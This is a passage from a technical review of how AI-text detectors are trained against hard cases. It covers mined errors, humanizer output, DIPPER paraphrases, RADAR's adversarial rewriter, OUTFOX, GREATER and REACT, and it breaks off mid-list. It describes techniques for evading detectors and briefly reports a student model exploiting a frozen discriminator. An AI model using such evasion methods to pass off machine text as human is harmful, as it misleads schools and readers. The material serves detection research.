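Retraining also works on AI text that the detector misses. In early 2025, Pangram entered a competition based on RAID, the public benchmark that Thorat also used. RAID includes text from older and weaker generators, such as GPT-2, and from base models, which are language models without the later training that turns them into chatbots. Pangram had trained its classifier only on chatbot output. The classifier rarely flagged human text in RAID, but it missed a lot of the AI text.

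Emi and colleagues therefore ran the detector over the AI half of RAID's training data and took the 50,000 AI texts with the largest errors. They added these texts and their 50,000 human counterparts to the training set and trained again. This procedure automatically adds more of the kinds of text the detector is worst at. For example, if the detector misses poetry by base models more often than news by chatbots, the next training set contains more of that poetry. The 2024 loop sampled false positives at random. Taking the largest errors instead gives the strongest training signal but is more likely to pick up damaged or unrepresentative texts.

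The retrained detector came first on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and LLaMA, and second across all generators. It also tied for first place on text that the organisers had altered to evade detection, even though Emi and colleagues had mined only unaltered text. Mining alone doesn't explain that result, because they also took other steps that would help against altered text. They removed invisible characters and standardised letter case before classification, machine-translated about a fifth of the English training texts, and hid between 15% and 75% of the tokens in half of the training examples. Hiding tokens prevents the network from relying on a few telltale phrases.

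This version of the method needs many AI texts with reliable labels, which RAID provided but developers seldom have for real-world text. They can generate AI text themselves, but they have to pay for every text before finding out whether it is difficult. The competition entry also produced more false positives than Pangram's commercial detector, because base models such as GPT-2 imitate ordinary human writing less predictably than chatbots do, so a detector has to flag a wider range of styles to catch them. Emi and colleagues judged that catching base models was worth the extra false positives in a competition but not for customers, who rarely encounter text from GPT-2.

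### Mining in later Pangram models

In a public account of its method, Pangram says the 2024 loop ran for several cycles. The company says the starting data did not contain enough signal to raise accuracy from 99% to 99.999%.

Some kinds of human text remain difficult. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports false positive rates for a model released in May 2026. The model wrongly flagged 0.49% of 12,769 poems, or about 63, compared with 0.02% of academic writing in English. A large collection of old poems would be an obvious place to look next for texts to retrain on. For academic writing put through Google Translate, the rate was 0.17%, but that was one error in 600 texts. Pangram says that false positives on translated human text rose slightly in this version while the overall rate fell, so retraining can make a detector worse on one kind of text even as its average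 improves.

Glickenhaus and colleagues introduced Pangram 4 two months later, with a reported false positive rate of 0.0041%. They say it handles unfamiliar text and adversarial attacks better than Pangram 3. Mining alone can't explain the gain, because Pangram 4 also got better at locating AI edits within a document, a task the 2024 loop was not designed for.

### Adding text from humanizers

Besides mining existing texts for difficult ones, developers can make new ones by running AI text through humanizers and paraphrasing tools. Masrour and colleagues did this for DAMAGE, after examining 19 of these tools and sorting them into three tiers by the quality of their output. The best tools preserved the tone and meaning of the original, while the worst inserted invented citations, stray characters and nonsensical sentences.

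They started with educational web pages as a stand-in for student writing, made a mirror of each, and ran both the human pages and the mirrors through tools from the top tier. Rewritten human pages kept the label "human" and rewritten mirrors kept the label "AI", to teach the detector that rewriting doesn't change who wrote the original. If they had rewritten only the AI half, the network could have reached a low loss by learning to recognise the tools' output, and it might then have flagged any student who used a paraphrasing tool on their own essay.

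Evidence from other detectors suggests that this danger is real. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary human documents, then paraphrased those documents and scored them again. Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased documents, a RoBERTa classifier flagged 7%, and RADAR flagged 3%. It is debatable, though, whether a paraphrased human essay should count as human, and Masrour and colleagues acknowledge that their label is a choice made for training.

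The tools' subscriptions limited how much text the researchers could humanize, so humanized text made up only about 0.7% of their dataset, and they repeated it 18 times during training. They compared the resulting detector with a baseline trained on mirrors but no humanized text. Both classified student essays, many of them by people learning English.

| Detector | Humanized AI text caught at default threshold | False positives at default threshold | Humanized AI text caught at 5% false positives |
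|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.1% | 0.27% | 95.7% |
| DAMAGE | 97.5% | 3.40% | 98.3% |

When Masrour and colleagues set both detectors to the same false positive rate, adding humanized training data raised detection by only 2.6 percentage points. At the default thresholds the gain seemed to be 24 points, but false positives also rose more than twelvefold, to 34 in every 1,000 human essays. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from the detector labelling more texts of every kind as AI. The baseline, trained on ordinary mirrors, already detected 95.7% of humanized texts at a 5% false positive rate, though few schools could tolerate that many false positives.

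The trade-off got worse when Masrour and colleagues trained the detector on output from all three tiers of tools. It caught 98.9% of humanized text at its default threshold but wrongly flagged 6% of human essays. The low-quality tools produce garbled prose, and a network that learns to treat this as a sign of AI will probably flag weak writers too. Leaving out the rewritten human pages lowered detection at the default threshold from 97.5% to 95.6% and left false positives about the same. That comparison used ordinary human essays, so it doesn't show what would happen to students who had paraphrased their own work.

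Pangram (2025) faced the same choice with its commercial detector. In the company's tests on 20 humanizers, the detector caught 90% to 100% of the output from each. Pangram says that some of its internal models caught nearly all humanized text, but that it did not release them because they wrongly flagged more human writing. It also says that most of the rewritten texts the released detector missed were so garbled that they barely resembled English.

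### Whether training on one tool helps against another

New humanizers appear all the time, so training on their output would be of limited use if it only worked for the tools in the training set. Masrour and colleagues say that DAMAGE can recognise text from unfamiliar humanizers, but they trained on several tools at once and give no separate results for tools they had left out. Their closest test used a rewriter they built from humanized texts that had got past the detector. At its default threshold, DAMAGE still caught 93.2% of 2,000 AI essays processed by this rewriter. They think the language model behind the rewriter leaves patterns that training it this way can't remove. However, they tested only one version of the rewriter and did not adapt it further.

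Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*. They trained a detector to classify texts as human-written, lightly edited by AI, heavily rewritten by AI, or fully AI-generated. They made extra training data with only one paraphrasing tool, DIPPER, a language model trained to reword whole paragraphs while keeping their meaning. Each paraphrased text kept its original label. One version of the detector trained on texts paraphrased once, and another also trained on texts paraphrased twice. They tested all versions on further DIPPER output and on paraphrases by GPT-5.1, which was not used in training.

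The table gives the accuracy on BBC news articles and their GPT-4o versions. Guessing would give about 25%.

| Training data | No paraphrasing | With one DIPPER round | With one and two DIPPER rounds | GPT-5.1 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrases | 98.1% | 77.0% | 66.5% | 62.1% |
| One round | 98.6% | 94.8% | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| One and two rounds | 96.4% | 94.0% | 92.4% | 87.2% |

The first round brought nearly all the benefit. Even on texts that had been through DIPPER twice, the detector did slightly better when the paraphrases in its training data had been through it only once. Training on just a quarter of the single-round paraphrases brought accuracy on the one-round test to 90.8%, more than three-quarters of the way from 77.0% to 94.8%.

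Training on DIPPER also raised accuracy against GPT-5.1 by 25 points. When Claude Sonnet 4 had written the AI versions instead of GPT-4o, one round raised accuracy on GPT-5.1's paraphrases from 49% to 81%, and adding the second lowered it to 79%. The benefit of training on one paraphraser therefore carries over to another, though not completely. In both cases, the detector remained about 8 to 14 points less accurate on the paraphraser it hadn't trained on than on the one it had.

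The cost was that accuracy on untouched articles fell from 98.1% to 96.4% after training on both rounds.

Paraphrased training data can help a detector recognise rewritten text, but it can also lower accuracy on text from a new generator. The detector trained on GPT-4o text without paraphrases classified 93.9% of the Claude versions correctly. Accuracy fell to 90.6% with one round of paraphrases in the training data and to 88.8% with two. For detectors trained on Claude text and tested on GPT-4o text, accuracy stayed at about 90% with or without paraphrases.

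Unlike Masrour and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues paraphrased only the texts with some AI involvement. Signs of DIPPER's rewording in their training data therefore always meant that the text was not purely human. The network may have used these signs as a shortcut, and some of the carry-over to GPT-5.1 could come from features that its paraphrases share with DIPPER's. A test on paraphrased human articles would help to settle this, but their experiments don't include one.

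## Training the detector against a rewriting model that learns

A paraphrasing tool such as DIPPER doesn't change as a detector learns to recognise its output, so its examples get easier during training. In RADAR, Hu and colleagues trained the detector against a rewriting model that also learns. Once the detector recognises one kind of rewrite, the rewriting model no longer earns a reward for it and has to find another. Hu and colleagues believe theirs was the first AI-text detector trained this way.

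### One round of training

RADAR uses three language models. The generator writes the AI text, and its weights never change. The rewriter produces a new version of that text. It starts out as T5-large, a general model for turning one text into another. The detector starts out as RoBERTa-large.

For the human half of the training data, Hu and colleagues took 160,000 documents from WebText, a collection of web pages. They gave the generator the first 30 tokens of each document and had it continue, up to a limit of 200 tokens. They repeated this procedure for eight generators of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters, producing eight RADAR detectors. Four of the generators were base models, and the other four were instruction-tuned versions of the same models, trained further to follow requests.

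Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw human texts with their AI counterparts, and have the rewriter reword each AI text.
2. Score every rewrite with the detector. The score is the rewriter's reward.
3. When there are 256 sets of human text, AI text and rewrite, update the rewriter so that high-scoring rewrites become more likely.
4. Update the detector on the same 256 sets.
5. Discard the sets and measure the detector's AUROC on separate validation texts.

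Hu and colleagues stop training when the validation AUROC no longer improves, and keep the detector from the best round. The validation set consists of 4,007 human documents and their AI continuations, with no rewrites. They therefore select the detector that performs best on unrewritten AI text, although the method is meant to recognise rewritten text.

### Updating the rewriter

RADAR's detector outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that a human wrote the text x. The reward for a rewrite is D(rewrite).

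The rewriter can't learn from the detector's gradient directly, because it chooses whole tokens, and a token can't change by a small amount. Hu and colleagues use a policy gradient instead. The rewriter samples several rewrites, and training raises the probability of those with higher rewards than the others. Their algorithm is a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the rewriter.

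The program first normalises the rewards across the 256 sets, which usually means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a rewrite with a reward of 0.7 has an advantage A of +1, and one with a reward of 0.3 has an advantage of −1. The update then minimises

rewriter loss = −average of [min(clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε), r) × A] − γS

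where r is the probability of the rewrite under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, for example, a successful rewrite stops influencing the update once its probability has risen by 20%. Without that limit, a few lucky rewrites could take over the rewriter's behaviour. In the formula as Hu and colleagues print it, the limit applies only to increases, so a rewrite with a negative advantage can keep losing probability. Standard PPO limits those decreases too.

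S is the entropy of the rewriter's choices, which is high when the rewriter spreads probability over many different rewrites. Subtracting γS only slightly rewards variety, because γ is 0.01.

Normalising the rewards keeps the rewriter learning even when the detector catches almost every rewrite. If the detector scores every rewrite between 0.01 and 0.03, those near 0.03 still get a large positive advantage. But differences that small may be mostly noise.

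### Updating the detector

The detector's loss has one term for each kind of text:

detector loss = −log D(human) − λ log(1 − D(AI)) − λ log(1 − D(rewrite))

Every human text comes with two AI texts, the original and the rewrite. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 so that the two together count as much as the human text.

Suppose the detector gives a human text a 0.9 probability of being human-written, its AI counterpart 0.2 and the rewrite 0.7. The detector is wrong only about the rewrite. The table shows the loss for these scores and the loss after training has lowered the rewrite's score to 0.3, with the other two unchanged.

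| Text | Human probability before | Weighted loss before | Human probability after | Weighted loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| AI | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Rewrite | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Total | | 0.82 | | 0.40 |

The rewrite accounts for almost three-quarters of the loss before the update, so it influences the detector's weights the most. The update lowers the loss from 0.82 to 0.40 and the rewriter's reward for the same text from 0.7 to 0.3. In the next round, a rewrite that scores 0.5 may be among the best available, and the rewriter shifts towards whatever raised that rewrite's score.

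### What RADAR achieved in 2023

Hu and colleagues tested the detectors on 500 news articles, 312 Wikipedia passages, 500 short stories and 90 TOEFL essays, and AI continuations of each. They then paraphrased the AI texts with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had not used in training. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over the eight generators and four test sets.

| Detector | Plain AI text | Rewritten by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Rewritten by RADAR's own rewriter |
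|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.922 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 0.900 | 0.627 | 0.806 |
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.426 | 0.209 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.651 | 0.820 |

Log rank and entropy are zero-shot measures. Log rank measures how high each word ranks among the generator's predictions for the next word, and entropy measures how uncertain those predictions are. On plain AI text, log rank was the best of the seven detectors and RADAR was somewhat worse. When the text was paraphrased, RADAR's average hardly changed, but log rank fell below chance. On text paraphrased by RADAR's own rewriter, log rank gave the human text the higher AI score in about 79% of human-AI pairs.

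RADAR also reached about 0.9 on text paraphrased by DIPPER. In a test on news articles, several successive rounds of paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 Turbo did not defeat it. It also worked on human articles that GPT-3.5 Turbo had paraphrased, which Hu and colleagues counted as AI text. Masrour and colleagues labelled such text as human for DAMAGE. If a detector flagged a student's own essay after a paraphrasing tool had reworded it, the flag would be a false positive under DAMAGE's labelling and a correct detection under RADAR's.

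The averages combine very different results for different generators. On GPT-3.5 Turbo's paraphrases, the detector for Camel-5B averaged 0.973 across the four test sets, and the one for LLaMA-7B averaged 0.712. Some test labels are also doubtful. The detector gave one continuation by Camel-5B only a 0.3% probability of being AI, but the text was nearly identical to the original news story, with a few words added at the end, so the detector was arguably right.

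It is also hard to tell how much the learning rewriter contributed. Each RADAR detector was trained on text from the generator it was tested on, whereas the only generator used to train OpenAI's detector was GPT-2. Hu and colleagues do not report results for a detector trained on the same data without a rewriter, or for one trained against a rewriter with fixed weights. Masrour and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues later improved detection of rewritten text using fixed tools, so some of RADAR's robustness might have come from training on any reasonable set of paraphrases. *RAID* (2024) found that RADAR was much more robust to attacks than other detectors, but RADAR does poorly in several later comparisons.

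The rewriter seems to have been losing to the detector by the end of training. RADAR's detector recognised its rewriter's output more easily than plain AI text, with an AUROC of 0.922 compared with 0.856. The rewriter probably left traces that the detector had learned to recognise, much as Masrour and colleagues suspected of their own rewriter.

### Transfer to other generators

Hu and colleagues also tested each detector on text from the other seven generators. They measured transfer from generator A to generator B as a ratio:

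transfer = AUROC of A's detector on B's text / AUROC of B's own detector on B's text

On LLaMA-7B's text, the detector trained on Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, reached 95.0% of the AUROC of LLaMA's own detector. LLaMA's detector reached only 68.2% of the AUROC of Vicuna's own detector on Vicuna's text. These percentages overstate how well the detectors transfer, because random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. Vicuna's own detector had an AUROC of 0.906, so random guessing would score 55%. The 68.2% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, which is of little use. The 95.0% corresponds to about 0.77 and is high partly because LLaMA's own detector reached only about 0.81.

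Hu and colleagues give the AUROCs themselves for the four instruction-tuned generators. Each row of this table is a source of plain AI text, and each column is a detector.

| AI text from | Vicuna detector | Dolly-V1 detector | Camel detector | Dolly-V2 detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.906 | 0.822 | 0.749 | 0.684 |
| Dolly-V1-6B | 0.877 | 0.859 | 0.722 | 0.764 |
| Camel-5B | 0.882 | 0.883 | 0.920 | 0.764 |
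| Dolly-V2-3B | 0.794 | 0.727 | 0.642 | 0.769 |

Vicuna's detector did better on text from both Dolly models than those models' own detectors did. Camel's detector was excellent on Camel's text and mediocre on text from the other seven models. A developer could hardly have predicted from the table that it would score 0.915 on text from GPT-4, a far stronger model than any of the eight.

Across all eight generators, detectors trained on text from instruction-tuned models generally transferred better than those trained on text from the corresponding base models, and model size made no clear difference. When GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the test texts, average transfer rose by 11.6%, probably because the same model had reworded all of them. Detectors trained on Vicuna's text transferred well to LLaMA, a base model, but not all detectors recognise text from base models. Xu, Zhong and colleagues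 (2026) found in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* that two commercial detectors often judged text from base models to be human-written, but not text from their instruction-tuned versions.

### The effect of the loss weight

Because RADAR was slightly worse than some older detectors on plain AI text, Hu and colleagues checked whether a different λ would help. They trained ten detectors on Vicuna's text, with λ from 0.1 to 1.0. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 increased the AUROC from 0.906 to 0.937 on plain text and from 0.892 to 0.920 on GPT-3.5 Turbo's paraphrases.

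It is odd that λ should matter this much. With unlimited data and ideal training, the detector would settle on

D(x) = f_human(x) / (f_human(x) + λ[f_AI(x) + f_rewrite(x)])

where each f is the probability of the text in that collection. For given collections, a larger λ lowers every score but leaves the texts in the same order, and AUROC depends only on the order. The improvement must therefore come from the way training unfolds, including what the rewriter learns along the way, or from chance. Hu and colleagues compared the ten detectors on the same four test sets that they used for their main results, so the best value may partly reflect the peculiarities of those texts.

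The weight λ also can't change the balance between plain and rewritten AI text, because it multiplies both terms. A developer who cared more about plain AI text would need a separate weight for each term.

### How joint training fails

Training two networks against each other is less reliable than training one. The table lists four ways it can fail, what a developer might notice, and what Hu and colleagues tested.

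| Failure | What a developer might notice | Tests of RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| The rewriter finds one trick | The same phrases turn up in rewrites of unrelated texts | None of variety |
| The rewriter drifts from the meaning | Rewrites score well but no longer match the originals | Indirect tests of quality |
| The detector forgets plain AI text | AUROC on plain text falls while rewrites get easier to detect | AUROC on plain text after every round |
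| Training cycles without settling | The rewriter's reward repeatedly rises and falls | Training curves for one generator |

### A rewriter that finds one trick

In image generation, this failure is called mode collapse, where the generator produces nearly the same output for many different inputs. According to Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common, for example when the pictures all share one colour scheme. A rewriter that has collapsed gives the detector thousands of examples of the same trick, so the detector learns little about any other.

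Partial collapse is easy to miss in text. *MaskGAN* (2018), which trained a text generator adversarially, measured collapse by the share of short word sequences that were unique across many samples. For four-word sequences, the share was 88.2%, compared with 91.9% for an ordinary language model. No two complete samples were identical, so a check for duplicate texts would have missed the collapse. RADAR's entropy term is meant to prevent collapse, but Hu and colleagues do not report how varied the rewrites were.

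The rewriter may also learn to fool the detector with a trick that doesn't make its text more like human writing. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) saw a similar problem in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, where they trained a small "student" model to imitate GPT-5's answers. They rewarded the student using a discriminator that told its answers apart from GPT-5's. When they froze the discriminator, the student began to exploit it after about 300 training steps, producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that were nothing like GPT-5's. When they kept updating the discriminator alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. A discriminator that keeps learning can start to penalize overlong answers as soon as they become common. This is good evidence for updating both the rewriter and the detector, as RADAR does, although Ye and colleagues aimed to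 improve the student and did not test the discriminator as a detector.

### A rewriter that drifts from the meaning

RADAR's reward depends only on how human the detector rates the rewrite. If the rewriter replaced an AI-written paragraph about tax law with a human-sounding anecdote about a dog, it would earn the full reward. Such rewrites might still be useful training examples, because the detector has to recognise AI text on any subject. But someone submitting a tax essay would need the rewrite to stay about tax law, so the detector would be training on rewrites unlike those it has to classify in use. In the worst case, the rewriter might reproduce a passage that a person wrote, and the detector would then train on human writing labelled as AI.

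*LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024) trained a rewriter to make arguments more appropriate, using two safeguards that RADAR lacks. The reward included a measure of how much of the content survived, and a penalty discouraged the rewriter from moving too far from its initial word probabilities.

Rewarding similarity to the original can discourage a rewriter from changing the text. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) trained a rewriter to make texts harder to translate, and at first gave it more reward the closer the rewrite stayed to the original. The rewriter made only minimal edits and collapsed earlier. The final version instead gave 0.5 to rewrites with a similarity of at least 0.70 and subtracted 0.5 from the rest, so similarity above 0.70 earned no extra reward.

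Hu and colleagues checked the quality of the rewrites in two ways. First, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate how human the rewriters' output was for 100 documents. The trained rewriters beat the original T5-large, but this test does not measure whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. The second test used pairs of questions with the same meaning from Quora, a question-and-answer website. It scored rewrites on their overlap with a known paraphrase, with a penalty for copying the input. The trained rewriters again did better than T5-large, which suggests that their rewrites preserved at least some of the meaning. But a one-sentence question offers far fewer chances to change the meaning than a 200-token passage.

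### A detector that forgets

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train only on new material, so a detector trained only on rewrites could gradually stop recognising plain AI text. To reduce this risk, RADAR includes plain AI text in every update and tests the detector on it after every round. Hu and colleagues attribute RADAR's lower score on plain text to a tradeoff with robustness to paraphrasing. Measuring the size of that tradeoff would require a version trained on plain text alone.

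The detector can also forget earlier rewrites, and RADAR doesn't prevent this because it discards its 256 sets after each round. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, describe a cycle that can result. The discriminator learns to recognise a collapsed generator's output, and the generator switches to a different kind. As the discriminator adapts, it loses its ability to recognise the first kind, so the generator can return to producing it. They reduced the problem by penalising changes to the weights that had mattered most for earlier samples, which improved results on both images and short captions. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, also link forgetting to mode collapse and find that it can prevent training from converging.

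A simpler remedy is to keep some of the old samples. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, 2026) added this to the method of Ye and colleagues. They kept a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons between teacher and student answers and drew half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still learned only from its newest answers. They did one run with the pool and one without, each for 748 updates, and compared how well the discriminator recognised the student's latest answers.

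| | Latest answers only | With the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Times accuracy fell below chance | 6 | 1 |
| Lowest accuracy | 41.4% | 46.1% |
| Standard deviation of accuracy over time | 8.7 points | 6.8 points |

Each discriminator was paired with a different student, so the comparison is between whole systems, not just the discriminators. The same change would be easy to make in RADAR by mixing rewrites from earlier rounds into step 4, but Hu and colleagues did not try it.

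### Training that never settles

Even if neither model forgets anything, the two can keep adjusting to each other indefinitely. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, show this with a generator and a discriminator that have one adjustable number each. To apply their example to text, let θ be the average sentence length of the rewriter's output minus that of human writing. If a text's average sentence length exceeds the human average by x, the detector gives it an AI score of ψx, so a positive ψ means that longer sentences raise the score.

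Suppose the rewriter's sentences are too long. The detector raises ψ, and the rewriter responds by shortening its sentences. When the difference reaches zero, ψ is at its highest, because the detector has been raising it all along. The rewriter therefore keeps going and makes its sentences too short. The detector now has to reverse its rule, and the same thing happens on the other side. For very small steps, the changes follow

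dθ/dt = −kψ and dψ/dt = kθ

where k is positive and depends on the current score. It follows that θ² + ψ² never changes. If training starts with θ = 1 and ψ = 0, the pair moves around a circle of radius 1 and never gets to the centre, where the rewriter matches human writing and the detector ignores sentence length. With steps of realistic size, updating both models at once makes the circle grow. Alternating updates, like RADAR's, gave stable cycles in their experiments. Mescheder and colleagues prove that training does settle near the centre if the developer adds noise to the discriminator's inputs or penalises it for reacting too sharply to small changes.

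Cycling matters less when the goal is a detector rather than a generator, because the developer can save the detector from a good round and ignore the rest. But RADAR chooses that round by the detector's performance on AI text that has not been rewritten, so it could choose a detector that is weak against rewritten text.

Hu and colleagues show training curves for one generator, Camel-5B, in which both losses level off and the validation AUROC stabilises. Camel's detector was the best of the eight, so its curves may not be typical. With much less data, RADAR can be very unstable. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, trained it on small samples while testing a rival method, and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. With 32 training examples, their smallest setting, RADAR averaged 77% accuracy on one dataset, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points.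 An ordinary RoBERTa classifier averaged 88%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 256 examples, RADAR reached 97% on that dataset and was stable, but on RAID it still averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. The original RADAR had 160,000 human documents, so it may not have been as unstable. Even so, these results make it risky to rely on a single training run, and Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs.

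Training also depends on keeping the two models evenly matched. Ye and colleagues warmed up their student and discriminator separately on GPT-5's answers before training them against each other. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the student's score on their main test fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 it got from copying GPT-5's answers without a discriminator. Skipping the student's warm-up lowered the score to 49.7, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the discriminator finding the early answers too easy to tell apart. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) had to slow its discriminator by updating it only once for every five updates of the music model during the first 200 steps. RADAR has no such adjustment. Its two models start from ordinary pretrained weights, use the same initial learning rate, and take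 turns training on each batch of 256 sets.

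## Training with prompted rewriters and word-level edits

RADAR trains its rewriter by reinforcement learning, which needs a lot of text and can be unstable with small samples. Three other systems create adversarial examples without reinforcement learning. OUTFOX and REACT prompt ready-made language models to write them, and GREATER swaps individual words.

### OUTFOX: learning from examples in the input

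*OUTFOX* (Koike, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2023) uses ChatGPT as both the detector and the adversary. Each model uses some of the other's output as examples for its own task. This is in-context learning, so neither model's weights change.

Koike and colleagues used argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. ChatGPT inferred an assignment from each essay, and three language models each wrote an essay on that assignment. This gave 15,400 sets per model, each containing an assignment, a student essay and an AI essay. The researchers kept 500 sets for validation and 500 for testing.

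To classify an essay, the detector first reads ten labelled essays on similar assignments, five by students and five by AI. The adversary reads ten AI essays and the detector's label for each, then writes a new essay meant to pass as human. It works from the assignment, so it can change an essay's content as well as its wording. In the adversarial version of the detector, the adversary wrote three of the five AI examples. Koike and colleagues ran this exchange only once, although the two models could in principle repeat it.

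The table shows results for essays by ChatGPT. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| Test essays | AI examples in the detector's input | AI essays caught | Student essays wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the adversary | Ordinary only | 24.8% | 1.2% | 39.4 |
| By the adversary | Ordinary and adversarial | 69.6% | 2.8% | 80.7 |
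| Ordinary | Ordinary only | 94.0% | 1.0% | 96.4 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary and adversarial | 92.4% | 2.2% | 95.0 |

Three adversarial essays raised detection of the adversary's work by 45 percentage points. The F1 score on ordinary essays fell only slightly, and Koike and colleagues describe the loss in performance as small, but the number of students wrongly flagged rose from 5 or 6 out of 500 to between 11 and 14. The detector gives a label without a score, so a school couldn't reduce these errors by raising the threshold.

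The source of the adversarial examples also affected how well the detector generalized. Training on essays paraphrased by DIPPER raised detection of DIPPER's paraphrases from 66.2% to 79.6%, but the detector caught only 20.8% of the adversary's essays. Training on the adversary's essays improved detection of both kinds of text, raising the rate for DIPPER's paraphrases to 72.4%.

OUTFOX can respond to a new kind of rewriting without retraining, as soon as someone adds examples of it. But its large language model has to process ten example essays for each essay it checks.

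### GREATER: editing the words that matter most

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, trained a detector called GREATER against an adversary that changes as few words as it can. The adversary can query the detector but has no access to its weights. To work out which words to change, it uses a surrogate, a separate detector whose internal calculations are open to it. For each AI text chosen for adversarial training:

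1. A small scoring network estimates how much each token matters to the classification, based on the surrogate's representation of the text.
2. The adversary shifts the numerical representations of the most important tokens in the direction that most changes the surrogate's output, and finds real words that fit the new values.
3. It substitutes these words one at a time until the detector's label changes or it runs out of important tokens.
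4. It reverses any substitution that proved unnecessary.
5. The detector trains on the original and the edited text, with the label "AI" for both.

Each training step updates both the scoring network and the detector, so the edits get harder to detect as the detector improves. The scoring network learns mainly to predict how strongly each token influences the surrogate, with a small additional reward for fooling the detector.

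Word substitutions harm detectors much more when they are chosen to do damage. *Attacking Only Half the Data* replaced about a fifth of the words in each text with synonyms, without consulting any detector, and the AUROC of its two trained classifiers fell by less than 0.03. Li and colleagues used five existing attack methods that search for damaging substitutions, and these fooled an ordinary classifier between 45% and 72% of the time.

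Small edits can still spoil a text. When attacking an ordinary classifier, GREATER's adversary changed about 7% of the tokens. In one passage on Scottish local government, it harmlessly changed "largest" to "biggest", but it also changed "Scottish Parliamentary" to "Grave Parliamentary". A detector trained on many such errors may learn to look for misplaced words.

### How GREATER compares with RADAR and OUTFOX

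Li and colleagues trained GREATER on 8,000 texts and tested it against 16 kinds of attack. Ten are general changes, such as paraphrasing, typing errors and words from other languages. The other six search for edits that fool the particular detector being attacked. The table gives attack success rates, the percentage of previously caught AI texts that a detector accepted as human after the attack. The "no defence" column shows results for the same network as GREATER's with ordinary training.

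| Attack | No defence | RADAR | OUTFOX | GREATER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing by DIPPER | 70.6 | 2.1 | 15.0 | 3.5 |
| Ten general changes, average | 33.8 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Six targeted attacks, average | 66.2 | 21.3 | Not tested | 12.4 |
| GREATER's own adversary (one of the six) | 96.6 | 71.0 | Not tested | 46.1 |

The paper's headline result, an attack success rate 0.67 percentage points below that of the best rival, understates GREATER's advantage. It compares GREATER's average over all 16 attacks, 5.53%, with OUTFOX's average over only the ten general changes, 6.20%. On those ten changes, GREATER's average was 4.4 points lower than OUTFOX's. Among the other detectors tested on all 16 attacks, the lowest average was 15.7%.

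RADAR, which trains on paraphrases, resisted them only slightly better than GREATER, even though GREATER never trained on them. Training on small, well-chosen edits can therefore help against much broader rewriting. RADAR did far worse than GREATER on changes that do not resemble paraphrasing. For example, an attack that replaced words with foreign equivalents succeeded 33% of the time against RADAR and 1% against GREATER. However, GREATER's own adversary still succeeded against it nearly half the time.

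Li and colleagues also compared training against an adversary that keeps learning with training on a fixed set of adversarial texts, which Hu and colleagues did not do for RADAR. After six passes through the training data, DIPPER's paraphrases fooled the detector trained on fixed texts 34.1% of the time and the one trained jointly with the adversary 3.5% of the time. This strongly supports updating both the detector and the adversary, but it doesn't show whether the harder edits helped or just the greater variety, because the fixed texts were the same in every pass.

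The benefit also varied with the detector's underlying network. In a separate paraphrasing test, GREATER's training cut the attack success rate from 82% to 2% for XLM-RoBERTa-large, but only from 97% to 43% for the much smaller ALBERT-large.

An attack success rate counts only AI texts, so a detector that labelled every text "AI" would get the best possible score, 0%. Li and colleagues report no false positive rate for English. Because their adversary edits only AI texts, the detector could learn to treat odd word choices as a sign of AI writing and flag language learners. The study reports accuracy only for German and Urdu, where GREATER classified 73% and 66% of texts correctly.

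### REACT: adversarial training on a few dozen texts

GREATER needs thousands of labelled texts, but a developer may have only a few from a new generator or an unfamiliar kind of writing. Duan and colleagues designed REACT for that situation and trained it on sets of 32, 64, 128 and 256 texts.

REACT's rewriter is Llama 3.2, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, and its weights stay fixed. To guide it, REACT keeps a pool of texts that starts out as the training set. Training on each text goes as follows:

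1. A small surrogate detector scores every text in the pool.
2. The rewriter receives the training text along with the pool's most human-looking and most AI-looking texts, as styles to imitate and to avoid.
3. The detector labels the rewrite, and the surrogate trains to predict that label.
4. The detector trains on the original text and the rewrite.
5. The rewrite goes into the pool.

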